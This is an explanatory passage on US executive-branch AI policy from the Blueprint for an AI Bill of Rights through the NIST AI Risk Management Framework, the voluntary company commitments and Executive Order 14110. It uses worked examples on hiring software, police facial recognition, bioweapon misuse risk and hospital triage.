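# US executive branch AI policy from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to Executive Order 14110

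## What a president can do about AI without Congress, and the two sets of concerns

Between October 2022 and October 2023, the administration of President Joe Biden issued four documents on artificial intelligence (AI). The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Leading AI companies then made eight promises to the White House, known as the voluntary commitments. Finally, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 ("the order"), which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

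Congress wrote none of the four, which largely explains who had to obey them and how easily a later president could undo them. They also responded to two different concerns. The Blueprint dealt with harms that software was already causing, such as a scoring tool unfairly turning away tenants. Parts of the order dealt with disasters that had not happened, such as an attack using a pathogen that a novice had made with help from an AI model.

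### Six instruments, from weakest to strongest

A president cannot pass a statute, and so can only advise, persuade, instruct federal officials, and use powers that Congress has already granted.

A statement of principles is only advice. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes itself in its legal disclaimer as a "non-binding" white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy". Nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not restrict the lawful activities of any agency, including police and intelligence services. A later president can ignore it without revoking it. Its influence depends on whether people with power adopt its ideas, as Biden did a year later when he listed the Blueprint in Executive Order 14110 among the steps he meant to build on.

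A voluntary standard has more practical detail but no more legal force. NIST has no general power to regulate, and its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (Tabassi, 2023) is a voluntary resource for organisations of any size and in any sector. Such a standard becomes binding when someone writes it into a contract or regulation. Biden tried to bring this about in the order. He told the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI RMF into safety guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, and told other officials to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. A later administration can have NIST rewrite the framework, but Congress required NIST to produce one, and only Congress can remove that requirement.

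The White House can negotiate public commitments from companies. Seven companies signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023 and eight more in September, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House's published text of the commitments, names no inspector or penalty. The companies said only that they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

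The companies' voluntary commitments may be indirectly enforceable. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could treat a broken public promise as deception. The FTC had already brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data. This approach would work best for specific promises, such as testing for a list of named risks, and would do little to enforce a pledge to "prioritize" research. The firm conceded that the wording gives the companies leeway. A new president cannot cancel a company's promise but can stop asking about it, and nothing in the text of the commitments prevents a company from withdrawing.

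A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal officials instructions they must follow. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by Trump's OMB director, required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they could not properly reduce its risks. The memorandum creates no rights or obligations for the public, and it affects private firms mainly as sellers to the government. Even then, the terms typically bind a contractor only after officials write them into procurement rules, as Brookings noted in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

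OMB needs only another memorandum to undo an earlier one. OMB Director Russell Vought rescinded and replaced Biden's version in a single sentence. But the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue this kind of guidance, so a new director can change its content but cannot rescind it without replacing it.

An executive order can have the force of law only when the president uses a power from Article II of the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a primer for members of Congress. A proclamation or presidential memorandum based on the same power has the same effect.

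In the classic example of a president exceeding his powers, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary in 1952 to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court struck the order down because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed it. Courts still use Justice Robert Jackson's scheme from that case, under which a president's power is greatest with Congress's authorisation, uncertain where Congress has been silent, and weakest against Congress's will. An order about how agencies use their own software is therefore fairly safe legally, but one telling a private laboratory what to do, with no statute behind it, could be struck down for the same reason as the steel seizure.

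A president also has limited power over federal spending and independent agencies. In 2018, a federal appeals court rejected Trump's attempt to withhold grants from cities that did not cooperate on immigration, because the power to spend belongs to Congress. Biden excluded independent regulatory agencies from the order's definition of "agency", and in its provisions on critical infrastructure he only "encouraged" them to act.

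An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but the next president can revoke it immediately, without consulting anyone, unless Congress has written it into statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's order in 2009. Agencies' actions under an order are harder to undo. When Trump revoked Biden's order, Brookings observed, the revocation did not itself deal with what agencies had done under it, and he began a review of those actions through a separate order.

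A president's strongest tool is an executive order that uses a statute to bind private firms. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities and make firms prioritise defence contracts. Trump invoked it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants operating during the COVID-19 pandemic. Biden invoked it in Executive Order 14110 to make developers of the largest AI models report to the government. He also used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for planned rules on cloud companies whose foreign customers train large models.

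An order that gets its legal force from a statute is bound by that statute's limits. A court can review whether the statute authorizes what the president has done, and judges tend to defer more on foreign affairs and national security than on domestic matters. A successor can revoke such an order as quickly as any other, but the statute remains law, so a later president can use the same power again.

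### The present-harm and catastrophic-risk agendas

The present-harm agenda is the view that AI policy should first address harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and unfair denial of services.

A landlord might pay a tenant-screening company to score applicants with software that uses their credit history and court records. Suppose the software counts eviction cases that the tenant won and ignores a housing voucher that would cover most of the rent. If some racial groups have more such cases on file and thinner credit histories, their members will score lower even when they would have paid on time. Rejected applicants often get no reason and have nobody to appeal to. No single refusal makes the news, but the damage comes from how many there are. The remedies are fairly ordinary and include testing the software for unequal results, telling applicants that a computer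 scored them, and giving them access to a person who can correct mistakes. Housing discrimination is already illegal, so much of this agenda is enforcing existing law when landlords use software to screen tenants.

Around 2022, its typical advocates were civil rights organisations, such as the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the American Civil Liberties Union, and research groups, such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. The Algorithmic Justice League grew out of Joy Buolamwini's work on face-analysis software, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

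The catastrophic-risk agenda is the view that AI policy should first prevent rare or future harms on a very large scale, such as AI-aided weapons or loss of human control.

The standard case here is someone with no laboratory training who wants to make a dangerous pathogen. Published science contains a good deal of relevant information, but such a person lacks the skill to use it and cannot easily ask an expert. An AI model that answers questions and helps diagnose failed attempts might supply some of the missing expertise. Executive Order 14110 refers to models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One success could kill a great many people, so advocates of this agenda want developers to test models before release and tell the government what they find, rather than wait for a first case.

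In 2022 these advocates included the Future of Life Institute, the newly founded Center for AI Safety, the Oxford-based Centre for the Governance of AI, and academics such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Some worked at the companies building the models.

The two camps are divided partly by the kind of evidence they have. A civil rights lawyer can point to someone already harmed, such as a rejected tenant, while a biosecurity researcher has to argue from tests, forecasts and the size of the possible loss. Critics in 2022 often called such arguments speculative, or a distraction that suited the industry. Defenders of these arguments reply that a policy that waits for victims has already failed if the first incident is a pandemic. Neither point refutes the other, and a person can support both agendas, but the camps disagree about which should come first when officials have limited time and legal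 power.

The two agendas also require different actions from a president. Federal agencies use software to make decisions about people, so an OMB memorandum can directly prevent some present harms, though not those caused by private landlords. The catastrophic-risk agenda concerns a handful of private companies whose work officials cannot see from outside. Making those companies disclose that work requires a statute, and the statutes a president can use are mostly about defence and emergencies.

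### Foundation models, training compute and model weights

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for a model that developers train once, at great expense, on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots. Most of the training needs no human labelling. The software predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and corrects the model slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times.

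The corrections change the model weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. A large model has many billions of weights, stored in a set of computer files. Anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model, or train it further and remove its safeguards. The White House fact sheet *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called weights "the most essential part of an AI system". Someone can steal a model by copying its weights, and a company that publishes them cannot take them back.

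Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. It differs from a chip's speed, which is a number of operations per second. For language models a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to process each token and four more to work out the corrections. A model with 70 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12), or 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Officials like this number because a company can estimate it before training begins. It says nothing directly about what the finished model can do.

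The tenant-screening tool may need so little compute that an office computer could train it, so a rule that applies only above a very large amount of compute will not cover it. A rule about decisions that affect people's housing, jobs or benefits will cover the screening tool, but not the model that coaches the would-be poisoner, because that model makes no decisions about people.

### What existed before 2022

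Before Biden took office, Trump had signed Executive Order 13859, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. It mainly aimed to promote American AI through research, data, technical standards and training.

On 3 December 2020 Trump issued *Executive Order 13960* on the government's own use of AI. He gave agencies nine principles, including that their AI be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. Agencies had to publish yearly inventories of how they used AI and fix or retire applications that did not comply. The order exempted defence and national security systems, research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It refers to privacy and civil rights throughout, so concern about present harms in federal software was official policy before Biden took office. Vought was still citing the order in 2025.

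Congress added the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 and is codified in the U.S. Code as the chapter *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. The act set up a coordinating office, an advisory committee and research institutes, and assigned NIST the work that led to the AI RMF. It also defined AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Biden adopted that definition in Executive Order 14110, and it is broad enough to cover both the tenant score and the chatbot.

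None of these three measures required a private developer to test a model or report on it.

### The four documents in order

- **4 October 2022:** OSTP publishes the Blueprint, a statement of principles.
- **26 January 2023:** NIST publishes the AI RMF, a voluntary standard.
- **21 July 2023:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make the voluntary commitments at the White House.
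- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which combines instructions to agencies with reporting duties for private firms under the DPA.

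## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

### From a magazine article to a 73-page text

The Blueprint began as an article in *Wired*. In October 2021, OSTP's director, the geneticist Eric Lander, and his deputy, the sociologist Alondra Nelson, called for a second bill of rights in *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021). The first had protected Americans from a powerful new government, and Lander and Nelson argued that people now needed similar protection from powerful technologies. They suggested a right to know when AI influences a decision about one's civil rights, freedom from AI that nobody has carefully audited for accuracy and bias, freedom from pervasive surveillance, and a right to meaningful recourse for harm. All five of the Blueprint's principles are recognisable in that list.

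Lander and Nelson also considered firmer enforcement than OSTP eventually delivered. The federal government could, for instance, refuse to buy software that violated the rights or require its contractors to comply with them. They mentioned new laws too, and thought states might adopt similar practices.

OSTP then spent a year consulting. It held six panel discussions and two listening sessions, which drew about 300 people, and met companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, trade groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce, and civil rights organisations. Its only formal request for written comments was about biometrics, technology that identifies people or infers things about them from their faces, voices or movements. The 130 responses came from groups as different as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The Future of Life Institute and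 the Centre for the Governance of AI, two of the main organisations working on catastrophic risk at the time, do not appear in OSTP's lists of respondents, panellists and meetings.

Lander resigned on 7 February 2022, before the Blueprint was finished, after subordinates went public with complaints of intimidation (Thomas 2022, *Science adviser Eric Lander resigns over verbal abuse of staff*). Nine days later Biden put Nelson in charge of the office, and she ran it for most of the remaining drafting (White House 2022, *President Biden Announces OSTP Leadership*). The Senate confirmed a permanent director, Arati Prabhakar, by 56 votes to 40 on 22 September (Thomas 2022, *Prabhakar Confirmed as OSTP Director*). OSTP published the Blueprint twelve days later.

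Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on the Blueprint at OSTP until August 2022, described its drafting to Hendrix (2022) in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. He said staff tried out ideas on federal agencies as they wrote, and needed time to make everyone in government comfortable with the result. Some colleagues asked at first why the staff were so negative about technology. He compared the protections to seat belts, which let people drive faster safely.

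### The five principles

OSTP addressed each principle to the public as "you":

1. **Safe and effective systems.** "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." Developers should consult affected communities and experts, test a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, and be prepared to withdraw it or never release it.
2. **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** "You should not face discrimination by algorithms", and people should design and use systems equitably. OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts" that disfavour people because of race, sex, religion, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
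3. **Data privacy.** Built-in safeguards should protect you from abusive data practices, and you should have "agency over how data about you is used".
4. **Notice and explanation.** You should know that someone is using an automated system, and understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect you.
5. **Human alternatives, consideration, and fallback.** "Where appropriate", you should have the choice of dealing with a human instead of the system. If something goes wrong, you should be able to reach someone with the power to put it right quickly.

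Most of the 73 pages are a technical companion, in which OSTP gave examples of the harms each principle was meant to prevent, listed practical steps, and pointed to existing laws and company practices that were similar. The steps are much more demanding than the principles suggest, but they are all recommendations, worded as things people "should" do.

The second principle counts unequal results as algorithmic discrimination only if they are "unjustified". OSTP wrote that such discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances, so the definition can cover results that are lawful. The right to opt out is weakened because it applies only "where appropriate". OSTP would decide what is appropriate by people's reasonable expectations in each context, which gives a company plenty of room to argue that it doesn't have to offer an opt-out.

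### Which systems the Blueprint covers

Under OSTP's two-part test, the Blueprint applies to (1) automated systems that (2) could meaningfully affect the public's "rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services".

The Blueprint defines an automated system as any system, software or process that uses computation to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, inform how officials carry out policy, collect data, or otherwise interact with people. OSTP excluded passive computing infrastructure, such as web hosting and data storage. The second half of the test, which requires a potential effect on rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources or services, narrows the scope more than the first. Rights include privacy, free speech, voting and protection from discrimination. Opportunities include fair access to education, housing, credit and jobs. Critical resources and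 services include healthcare, government benefits, financial services and safety. OSTP's examples of covered systems include tenant-screening software, plagiarism detectors, content moderation tools and electrical grid controls.

The term "AI" does not appear in the test. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that people broaden or narrow its meaning to suit their purposes. Someone selling logistic regression, a simple statistical method, may call it AI, while an agency that would rather not disclose its use may call it something else. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, interviewed alongside him, pointed out that many of the models used for mortgages and property appraisals are fairly simple. A rule written for neural networks would not cover them. At the time, the European Union had been debating the definition of AI in its AI Act for more than a year.

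This choice seems right for the harms OSTP had in mind, since a tenant rejected because of a score is harmed whether it came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. But it makes coverage harder to predict. The same face-matching software might unlock a phone, with little effect on anyone's rights, or, in a case OSTP described, control the door of a public housing block and send video to the police. A vendor cannot tell from the code alone whether the Blueprint applies, and OSTP never said how large an effect must be to count as meaningful.

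### A hiring algorithm under the five principles

Suppose a retail chain buys software that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs, and the vendor trained it on the chain's past hires, who were mostly men. OSTP cited a similar real case, in which a hiring tool that Reuters had traced to Amazon learned from a mostly male workforce and penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

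To show that the tool is safe and effective, the vendor should test it in conditions close to real use and give outside evaluators access. The tool should perform at least as well as the chain's existing recruiters. OSTP ruled out relying on a historical connection alone, so the vendor could not justify using a piece of information merely because past hires had it in common. That requirement is hard to meet for a product that works entirely by finding what past hires had in common. The chain should test the tool again on its own applicants and make a senior person responsible for it. It should then check whether the people ranked highest do the job well, rather than whether recruiters agree with the ranking.

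A test for discrimination can compare selection rates. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the software selects 60 men and 36 women for interviews. The rates are 30% and 18%, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Federal enforcement agencies have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. OSTP set no threshold, but wanted the chain to document every such disparity and justify any continued use of the software. The vendor should look for proxies, which are details that stand in for sex, such as membership of a women's club or a gap in employment, and remove them where it can. It should also compare several versions of the model and choose the one with the least adverse impact. If neither company can reduce the disparity enough, the chain should reconsider using the software.

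The data privacy principle would limit what the two companies collect. Employment is one of OSTP's "sensitive domains", along with health, education, criminal justice and personal finance, so the companies should use applicants' data only for functions strictly necessary to hiring unless an applicant separately consents. The vendor should not sell the data. Applicants should be able to see and correct their records. Where the law allows, they should also be able to withdraw consent and have their data removed from systems built with it, including machine learning models. Removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model can require retraining it.

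The chain should tell applicants about the software before or during the assessment, and name itself and the vendor. An explanation should come with the decision or soon after, and reflect the factors that actually produced it. A rejected applicant might learn, for example, that the software gave no credit for warehouse work done abroad. OSTP went further in the technical companion and called for "fully-transparent models" in sensitive domains, which people can understand by examining the model directly. A vendor selling a large neural network would struggle to meet that standard, even if it provided explanations.

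Finally, the applicant should be able to ask for a human reviewer. Most of this work would fall on the chain, which would need enough trained staff to respond in a reasonable time. Reviewers should know about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's answer. If a reviewer overturns a rejection, the chain should change the result throughout its systems, undo the consequences, and take steps to prevent the error from recurring. The vendor would have to build software that lets the chain do this.

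Existing law covered only part of this. Engler told Hendrix that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, could act against employers but not against vendors of hiring software such as HireVue. Venkatasubramanian replied that the Labor Department could issue hiring guidelines for federal contractors. The Blueprint was therefore most ambitious in what it expected of vendors, over whom the government had the least power.

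The full list of safeguards would overwhelm a small employer. OSTP said that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, but did not say which ones a business with ten employees and a cheap software subscription could skip.

### Police facial recognition

Suppose police use facial recognition software to compare a still from a shop's security camera with a database of driver's license photographs. The software returns the wrong man, and officers arrest him.

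Police use of facial recognition meets both parts of the scope test, and OSTP listed real-time facial recognition among its examples, especially in public places and at peaceful protests. It also cited the technology's role in wrongful arrests. If applied in full, the principles would require the police to test the software for accuracy in the conditions where they use it, check for racial disparities, and have a person review a match before acting on it. Under the principles, surveillance should also be strictly necessary, proportionate, and as unintrusive as possible.

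The Blueprint's exceptions weaken much of this protection. In its opening disclaimer, OSTP accepted that notice "may not be appropriate" in police work, or that officers may need to adjust it to protect their sources and methods. Police may consult the public in confidence or only to a limited extent, and may withhold evaluations of their software. OSTP also allowed them to use their own "alternate mechanisms" to protect civil rights. National security and defence agencies follow separate ethical principles, which the Blueprint may inform "where feasible".

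These exceptions mostly concern disclosure, which is what the wrongly arrested man needs most. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that police often use such tools during an investigation, long before anyone presents evidence in court, so courts may never scrutinize them. If the match is only a lead, the man's lawyer may not learn that it existed. Police have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because a suspect who knows how investigators are watching him can avoid them. But that is a better reason to delay notice during an investigation than to withhold it from someone already charged, and OSTP did not draw that distinction.

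The exceptions did not make secret or careless use lawful. Courts kept their existing authority, and privacy rules and Trump's 2020 order on federal AI still applied wherever they had before. Engler still called law enforcement an "enormous and somewhat disconcerting gap" in the administration's plans, partly because police agencies might not want to discuss their tools with the public.

### A language model misused for bioweapons

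A general-purpose language model is harder to fit into the scheme. Take again the novice who asks one for help with a dangerous pathogen.

The model is an automated system because it interacts with people, and it could affect "safety", which OSTP listed among the critical resources and services. Under the first principle, developers should not design systems with a "reasonably foreseeable possibility of endangering your safety or the safety of your community", and should guard against unintended but foreseeable uses. OSTP told them in the technical companion to identify risks from "purposeful misuse". A developer that followed this guidance would test whether the model could help with weapons and withhold it if the danger was too great.

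The other four principles offer almost nothing to people at risk from an epidemic. The model made no decision about them, and they may have given it no data. Telling them that the model exists would not protect them, and they cannot opt out of the risk.

Even the first principle fits general models badly. Read literally, it would rule out any useful system that someone could foreseeably use to cause harm, including a good chemistry tutor. OSTP softened it elsewhere by saying that developers should not use a system with unintended safety violations until they can mitigate the risk, but gave no way to judge how much weapons-related help is too much. Its testing advice suits software with one job, such as a hospital tool that predicts sepsis, because the developer can replicate the conditions of use and compare the tool with doctors. A general model is used in many different conditions, and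 the relevant comparison for weapons risk is between what a novice can do with the model and without it.

OSTP also favoured publishing test results wherever possible. Publishing the results of a bioweapons test could reveal a model's most dangerous abilities, although the national security exception would let a developer keep the details private. The Blueprint does not address protecting model weights from theft, or require developers to notify the government before training a more capable model.

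The misuse that OSTP did describe was on a smaller scale, such as stalkers following victims with devices made for finding lost property and apps producing fake nude images of women without their consent. None of its examples involved chemical or biological weapons. The timing partly explains this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the Blueprint came out. But groups concerned with catastrophic risks were already active in 2022. OSTP had chosen to focus on whose rights, opportunities and access a system affects, which naturally led it to examples about tenants, patients and job applicants.

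### What the disclaimer rules out

On the day OSTP published the Blueprint, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) described the principles as "core protections to which everyone in America should be entitled". OSTP said in the Blueprint's legal disclaimer that the text was not binding and was not government policy.

OSTP also stated in the disclaimer that the Blueprint does not change any statute or regulation, direct how anyone should interpret one, or determine the US position in international negotiations. The Blueprint creates no legal right or defence, so a rejected applicant cannot sue the retail chain for breaking the fourth principle. The chain also cannot defeat a discrimination claim by showing that it followed all five principles, because OSTP warned that doing so might not satisfy existing law.

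This caution was more or less unavoidable. OSTP has no power to regulate companies, and Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that its staff could not talk to regulators without lawyers present. If the Blueprint had claimed to reinterpret civil rights law, it would have invited a legal challenge, and agencies with authority over hiring or housing would probably have objected before it was released.

In its launch announcement, OSTP suggested that workers could cite the Blueprint when asking for better conditions, and that doctors and patients could ask which of its safeguards their hospital's software had. Agencies could also use their own powers. The National Law Review's *White House Unveils Blueprint to Guide Use of AI, Automated Systems Technology* pointed to a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services had proposed in July 2022 to prohibit algorithmic discrimination in health programmes.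 A year after the Blueprint's release, Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required federal agencies to follow several of the Blueprint's practices.

### Praise and criticism

Civil rights advocates welcomed the text. ReNika Moore, director of the ACLU's Racial Justice Program, said that people needed protection from "faulty and discriminatory artificial intelligence", much as the Constitution's Bill of Rights protects them from government (quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights*, 2022). Engler thought the text mattered even though many readers were tired of ethical principles for AI. He said the Trump administration had put a lot of effort into AI policy without describing the harms to civil liberties so broadly, and that a statement from the White House carries more weight than one from a company. Apart from policing, his main worry was that relying on individual agencies would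 leave gaps, as he saw no clear plan for university admissions or for life and car insurance.

Critics most often complained that the Blueprint had no force. Common Dreams reported that Khari Johnson of *Wired* called it "toothless against Big Tech". The Axios article *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* (2022) added that the White House was late, since IBM had published its own principles in 2017 and other governments and human rights groups had followed.

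Both points are accurate. Venkatasubramanian agreed that the text was not enough and called it a start. He argued that waiting for Congress to pass one large law might have produced nothing. Engler replied that the government had little authority over search engines and social media platforms, so anyone hoping for rules on those companies needed Congress. But he thought it was "probably a communications error" to call a long advisory document a bill of rights. That seems fair, since the original Bill of Rights is law that a person can invoke in court, and much of the disappointment came from readers who took the title literally.

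Some critics had rejected the comparison from the beginning. In October 2021, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wrote to the *Financial Times* about the original proposal. She argued that it rested on a misunderstanding of how power works in America, because it treated large technology companies as if they were governments (Omaar 2021). Companies cannot jail anyone and are already subject to the law, but this difference matters less to someone rejected by several landlords who all use the same screening company. And many of the systems that OSTP criticised belonged to governments, including software that cut off people's benefits.

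### Influence on state law

Venkatasubramanian hoped that allies in state legislatures would write the Blueprint's principles into their bills. Lawyers advising employers expected similar legislation, and the National Law Review told employers to watch for rules on notice, auditing and human alternatives.

Some states adopted the Blueprint by name without making it enforceable. In 2023 Connecticut set up a working group to assess it and advise on a state version. The same year, California's legislature passed a resolution affirming its commitment to the Blueprint's principles. Governor Gavin Newsom also told state agencies to build on the Blueprint in their guidelines for buying generative AI. Lander and Nelson had wanted the federal government to use its purchasing power in a similar way. New York legislators introduced an "artificial intelligence bill of rights" based on the five principles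 in 2023 and again in 2025, but did not pass it either year.

Colorado went furthest with its AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The Act uses OSTP's term "algorithmic discrimination" and defines it similarly, though it covers "unlawful" differences in treatment or impact where OSTP had written "unjustified". Companies that use AI for important decisions about jobs, housing or credit would have to disclose that use, give reasons for a refusal, let people correct wrong data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible. Vendors would also have duties, which would fill the gap Engler had described at the EEOC. The similarities suggest that Colorado borrowed from the Blueprint, although American law had dealt with unequal impact in hiring for decades before it.

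Polis signed the law with reservations, and technology companies complained about the cost. Legislators failed to agree on a narrower version and in August 2025 postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In December 2025 Trump singled out the law's ban on algorithmic discrimination in an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

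## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

When OSTP published the Blueprint, NIST had been working on the AI Risk Management Framework for more than a year. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required the agency to develop, within two years, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST had to provide methods for building trustworthy systems, assessing them and reducing their risks, and to define terms such as fairness, safety and transparency.

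Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, led the framework's development. NIST asked the public for information in July 2021 and published a concept paper that December, then drafts in March and August 2022. NIST (2022) announced the release of the August draft and part of a "Playbook" of suggested actions. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, a few weeks after the deadline. By then it had counted about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations.

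NIST wrote the framework for organisations that build, buy or use AI, whereas OSTP had addressed the Blueprint to the public. The framework treats the people those systems affect mainly as a group for the organisations to consult.

### Risk and trustworthiness

Tabassi defined risk as a "composite measure" of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. For harms, the simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

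risk = probability of the event × magnitude of the harm.

NIST did not prescribe this formula, but it shows why the definition is useful. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases and costs $10,000 has the same expected cost, $10 per case, as one that occurs once in 100 cases and costs $1,000. An organisation can therefore compare different kinds of problems and deal with the worst first.

The method works less well for catastrophes. A 1-in-100,000 chance of killing ten million people comes to 100 expected deaths. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the figure is 10,000, and there are no past cases to show which estimate is right. NIST warned more generally that a risk nobody can measure properly may be either high or low.

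An organisation reduces risk partly by making its AI more trustworthy. NIST listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

- **Valid and reliable.** Evidence shows that the system does its intended job and goes on doing it.
- **Safe.** Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- **Secure and resilient.** The system resists attacks and unauthorised access, and copes with unexpected events.
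- **Accountable and transparent.** People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
- **Explainable and interpretable.** People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means for them.
- **Privacy-enhanced.** The design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information.
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed.** The organisation deals with discrimination and other harmful bias, whether it comes from data, institutions or human judgement.

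NIST treated validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, since a system that gives wrong answers is not useful even if it is fair and private. The characteristics can conflict. For instance, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse. NIST wrote that analysis can show how large such a trade-off is, but not how to resolve it.

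### A hospital triage tool under the four functions

NIST organised the practical work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and divided them into 72 subcategories. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web version of this part of the framework, explains that the list is not a checklist and that organisations may select from it.

Suppose a hospital buys software that uses vital signs, age and the nurse's notes to estimate how urgently each adult in its emergency department needs a doctor.

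Most users would begin with **govern**, which continues while the tool is in use. The hospital makes a senior executive responsible for the tool, adds it to an inventory of its AI systems, trains the nurses and checks which laws apply. It also decides how much risk to accept and plans what staff will do if the vendor's software fails.

Next, the hospital has to **map** what the tool is for and whom it could hurt. It records that the tool advises nurses rather than replacing them, and that nobody should use it for children. It asks patients and outside experts what could go wrong. For example, the tool might send a critically ill person to the waiting room, or nurses might stop trusting their own judgement. The hospital estimates the likelihood and severity of each problem and makes an initial decision about whether to use AI for this job.

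To **measure** the risks, the hospital runs the tool on real patients for a year without showing nurses the scores. Suppose 1,000 of the patients were critically ill, and the nurses missed 80 of them while the tool missed 50. But 100 of the 1,000 spoke little English and had less detailed notes. Of these 100, the nurses missed 8 and the tool missed 12.

The hospital then has to **manage** the risks it has found. NIST's options are to mitigate a risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The hospital could reject the tool, or it could accept more errors for patients who speak little English because the tool does much better for everyone else. It would do better to have nurses assess those patients without the tool, ideally with an interpreter. On the trial's figures, that would leave 46 missed patients, fewer than if the hospital relied on nurses alone or the tool alone. The hospital would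 still need to document the remaining risk, monitor results, tell affected people about errors and be able to switch the tool off.

### Risks and rights

A right is supposed to limit an organisation's freedom to trade risks against benefits. If no interpreter or spare nurse were available, a hospital that looked only at total harm would choose the tool, because it misses 30 fewer patients. A patient who speaks little English could object to being put in more danger to make others safer. Under the Blueprint, she could expect the hospital to reduce or justify the disparity and, where appropriate, to offer her a human alternative. A hospital that follows the AI RMF should find and record the disparity, but may then accept it.

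Tabassi described the framework as "rights-preserving", and discrimination law applies to the hospital in any case. But NIST expressly declined to prescribe risk tolerance, which it defined as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It said organisations should follow the law and any guidelines for their sector. Where there are none, it said they should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves, so the hospital sets the tolerance for risks that fall mostly on its patients.

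In its comments on the second draft, the ACLU (2022) asked NIST to treat affected communities as key decision-makers rather than give them only a "consultative" role. In the final version, organisations need only consult these communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a hospital that tolerates more risk can consult fewer patients.

NIST had good reasons not to set a risk tolerance. No single level would suit both a triage tool and a film recommender, and a standards agency has no mandate to decide how many missed diagnoses are acceptable. Rights are also difficult to apply when every option harms someone. If the hospital rejected the tool to protect patients who speak little English, it would miss 34 more cases among its other patients.

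### How catastrophic risk entered the text

The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI both sent comments to NIST, though neither had a recorded part in the Blueprint.

The Future of Life Institute's *Response to the request for Information* urged NIST to look at AI risks through two "lenses". The first was the total effect of rare failures. A driverless car might fail only in unusual conditions, but with enough cars on the road, people would encounter those failures regularly. A recommendation algorithm that radicalised 0.1% of its users could affect a whole society. The second lens was alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The institute warned that powerful, badly aligned systems might endanger human survival.

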